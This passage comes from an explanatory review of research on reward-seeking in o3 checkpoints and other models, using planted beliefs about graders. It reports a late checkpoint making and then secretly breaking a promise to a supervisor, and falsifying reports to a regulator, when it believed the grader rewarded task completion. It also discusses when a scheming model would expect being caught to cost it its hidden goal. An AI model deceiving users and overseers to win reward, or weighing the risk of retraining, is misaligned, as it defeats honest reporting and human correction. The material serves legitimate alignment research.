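The results varied by task set. On short Python tasks and a task about keeping a promise, the gap between the grader and every rival almost certainly rose. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably fell (the probability that it rose was 0.17).

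Højmark and colleagues argue that if the documents had simply become more influential during training, the gap would have grown for every pair. This isn't quite right. Suppose a later checkpoint gives every planted preference k times as much weight. The gap between the grader and users becomes

2k(g − u),

while the gap between users and the leadership becomes

2k(u − l).

If users and leadership matter about equally, the gap between them stays near zero however large k gets. The gaps between parties other than the grader were small, so the fact that they stayed flat does not rule out a general increase in the documents' influence.

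Among the longest fifth of responses to the ten dilemma tasks, the share that mentioned a preference planted by the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. To see whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled at least one party's preference and confused none. The probability that the model had shifted toward the grader was still at least 0.997 in the comparison with each rival. But this restriction left very few responses from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% in each task and none in several.

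This check also accepts responses that recall only the grader's preference. In one hand-picked example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewarded single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes, and it used single quotes. A model that doesn't recall the conflict might assume that everyone wants single quotes, which is the belief transfer that the paired documents were meant to prevent.

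Forgetting one side of the pair was a problem for some of the models with known motives. After training on paired documents, the leadership-pleasing model correctly named EU law's preference only 27% of the time. It did so every time when trained on the EU documents alone. In a closer look at the same pair, 18% of its answers about EU law were cases where the model recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's.

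The o3 checkpoints did better when asked directly. They almost always identified the grader's preference correctly and usually identified the rival's, with no clear change in accuracy during training. That makes forgetting a less likely explanation for the rise, but a model that can state a fact when asked may still not recall it while writing code. Comparing only responses that mention both preferences would be a cleaner test, if the researchers could collect enough of them.

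They also considered simpler explanations for the rise. It remained when they compared responses of similar length or used percentage points instead of log-odds. On a scale from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for all four parties.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking still comes from one training run, and vigji's test on Olmo 3 did not replicate it.

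### Promises that depend on the grader

Coding style is convenient to study because nothing important depends on it. To test whether beliefs about the grader also affect honesty, Højmark and colleagues gave the early and late checkpoints one of two beliefs. One was that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other reversed these preferences.

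The model then had a programming task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise, using about 300 responses for each rate:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
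| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Its honesty again depended on this belief, slightly early in training and heavily later.

In one hand-picked response, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it could not finish honestly, but reasoned that the automatic tests would then fail. It decided to make the promise and break it, and did not tell the user.

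For the early checkpoint, both rates were well below the rate before finetuning. The model broke fewer promises even after learning that its grader rewards finishing the task. The researchers suspect that both rates fell because the two sets of documents made honesty and promise-keeping more salient. In the simple model above, this means that s fell.

If f is breaking the promise, the early rates correspond to s = −0.78 and g − d = 0.37. The log-odds are −0.41 when the grader rewards finishing the task and −1.15 when it rewards honesty, which gives the observed rates of 40% and 24%. Both rates can therefore be below the starting point even when the grader has more influence than the leadership. Finetuning the same checkpoint on documents about an unrelated topic would show how much of the fall came from the finetuning itself.

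The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before finetuning, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little overall. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. Perhaps this checkpoint had already assumed that graders mostly reward finished tasks, which it could reasonably have learned from capabilities training.

### Reward for its own sake or for something else

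The contrastive method can distinguish following the grader from following users or developers, but not terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being modified would both break the promise if they believed the grader would approve. Both hypotheses predict the same gap, so observing it gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

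In 2026, participants in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which kind of reward-seeking the late o3 checkpoint showed. Many people who first saw its reasoning had thought it cared only about reward in the current episode, and found this reassuring. One researcher who had studied the checkpoint thought the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is", and pointed to an earlier argument that a model seeking reward for some hidden purpose would think about reward just as often as one seeking it for its own sake.

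Another participant thought the checkpoint's behaviour did reveal its motive. By following such an obvious hint against the user's wishes, the checkpoint had shown its developers that it was misaligned. A schemer, meaning a model that hides its real goal while pursuing it over the long term, would avoid this, because the developers could easily train the behaviour away and might change the hidden goal too. On this view, the odd-or-even task is an honesty test in which only a model that cares mostly about immediate reward reveals its misalignment.

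The researcher gave several reasons why a schemer might follow the hint anyway. Training so far had put little pressure on the model to look aligned. The model might also know that developers do not normally respond to minor misbehaviour with retraining that would remove a hidden goal. It could have developed a general habit of seeking reward because this served its long-term goal, then followed the habit without thinking about the goal each time. The checkpoint often reasoned that nobody would catch it or that its behaviour was what people really wanted, so it may not have thought it was revealing anything.

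Much of the disagreement is about what the model expected to happen if its developers noticed. An instrumental reward-seeker should follow the hint if

B > p·L,

where B is how much a good score helps its further goal, p is the probability that following the hint leads to retraining that removes this goal, and L is how much it would then lose. The participant who saw an honesty test thought a schemer would consider p·L large. The researcher thought p might be tiny, and that a model could be right to think so.

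The participant still considered following the hint a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. The researcher doubted that this checkpoint was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, because it was not capable enough. The researcher was more worried that people would take loose evidence of reward-seeking as proof that a model had no further motive, including when more was at stake.

The odd answers are therefore evidence against a schemer that thinks getting caught would harm its goals, but little evidence against one that thinks getting caught would be harmless. An experimenter could test this by planting the belief that following such hints leads to extensive retraining. A model that cares only about the current episode should keep following the hints, while one that wants to protect a goal beyond the episode should stop.

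### Could a habit produce the gap?

A habit of doing whatever a description of a grader calls for could produce a grader gap. The copy that had read about a grader that rewards comprehensions would write comprehensions, and the other would write for-loops, without either working out which choice brings more reward. A habit of writing comprehensions could not produce the gap, because both copies would have that habit.

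*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum essay discussed in 2026, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Reflexes are habits that reward strengthened during training and that persist where they no longer help. According to the essay, it was easy to convince Anthropic's Claude Opus that a user disliked work that only looked successful, but nearly impossible to make it stop producing such work. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a gullible judge of the user's satisfaction, should have stopped.

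One of the researchers behind the contrastive experiments replied that the experiments showed models adapting to what they believe the grader rewards. The essay's author already believed this and had cited the study. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about everyday use, where the essay's author thought many of the problems people complain about were reflexes. A model could do both, pursuing reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training and falling back on reflexes elsewhere.

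The results from the reward-hacking models don't show whether the grader gap comes from a desire for reward or a habit of obeying graders, because Redwood's training could have strengthened either. In Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation influences what the model does, but it doesn't rule out a habit, because a habit triggered by recognising a grader would also depend on that representation.

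Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, a habit of obeying graders might count as reward-seeking, because the model's beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. The reward-seeking hypothesis in this reference requires more, namely that the model acts because of the reward it expects. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to separate what the grader asks for from what earns reward. In the following proposed tests, the documents first establish that the grader's guidelines ask for comprehensions, and then add another fact:

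| Added fact | Habit of obeying graders | Wants reward in this episode | Wants reward only to avoid retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug gives for-loops a higher score | Comprehensions | For-loops | For-loops |
| The scores have no effect on training | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | No reason to prefer either |
| The grader no longer scores this kind of task | Probably comprehensions | No reason to prefer either | No reason to prefer either |

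The bug is the best test of a habit because the habit and the desire for reward lead to opposite choices. Training a second copy of the model on documents in which the bug favours comprehensions would show whether mentioning for-loops had any effect of its own.

Another possible explanation is that the model associates graders with programming. A model that thinks more deeply about code might recall facts about a code grader more easily than facts about users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely related to programming, but they have not run this test. The gap rose on many of the tasks that involved a dilemma, which makes this explanation less likely, but those tasks also required the model to write code.

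If the model did not respond to the bug, the result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. The model might be following the guidelines out of habit, or might not have thought of the bug while writing its code. The experimenter could check the setup on a model trained to exploit scoring bugs that contradict a grader's written guidelines. If that model still wrote comprehensions, the documents would need more work.
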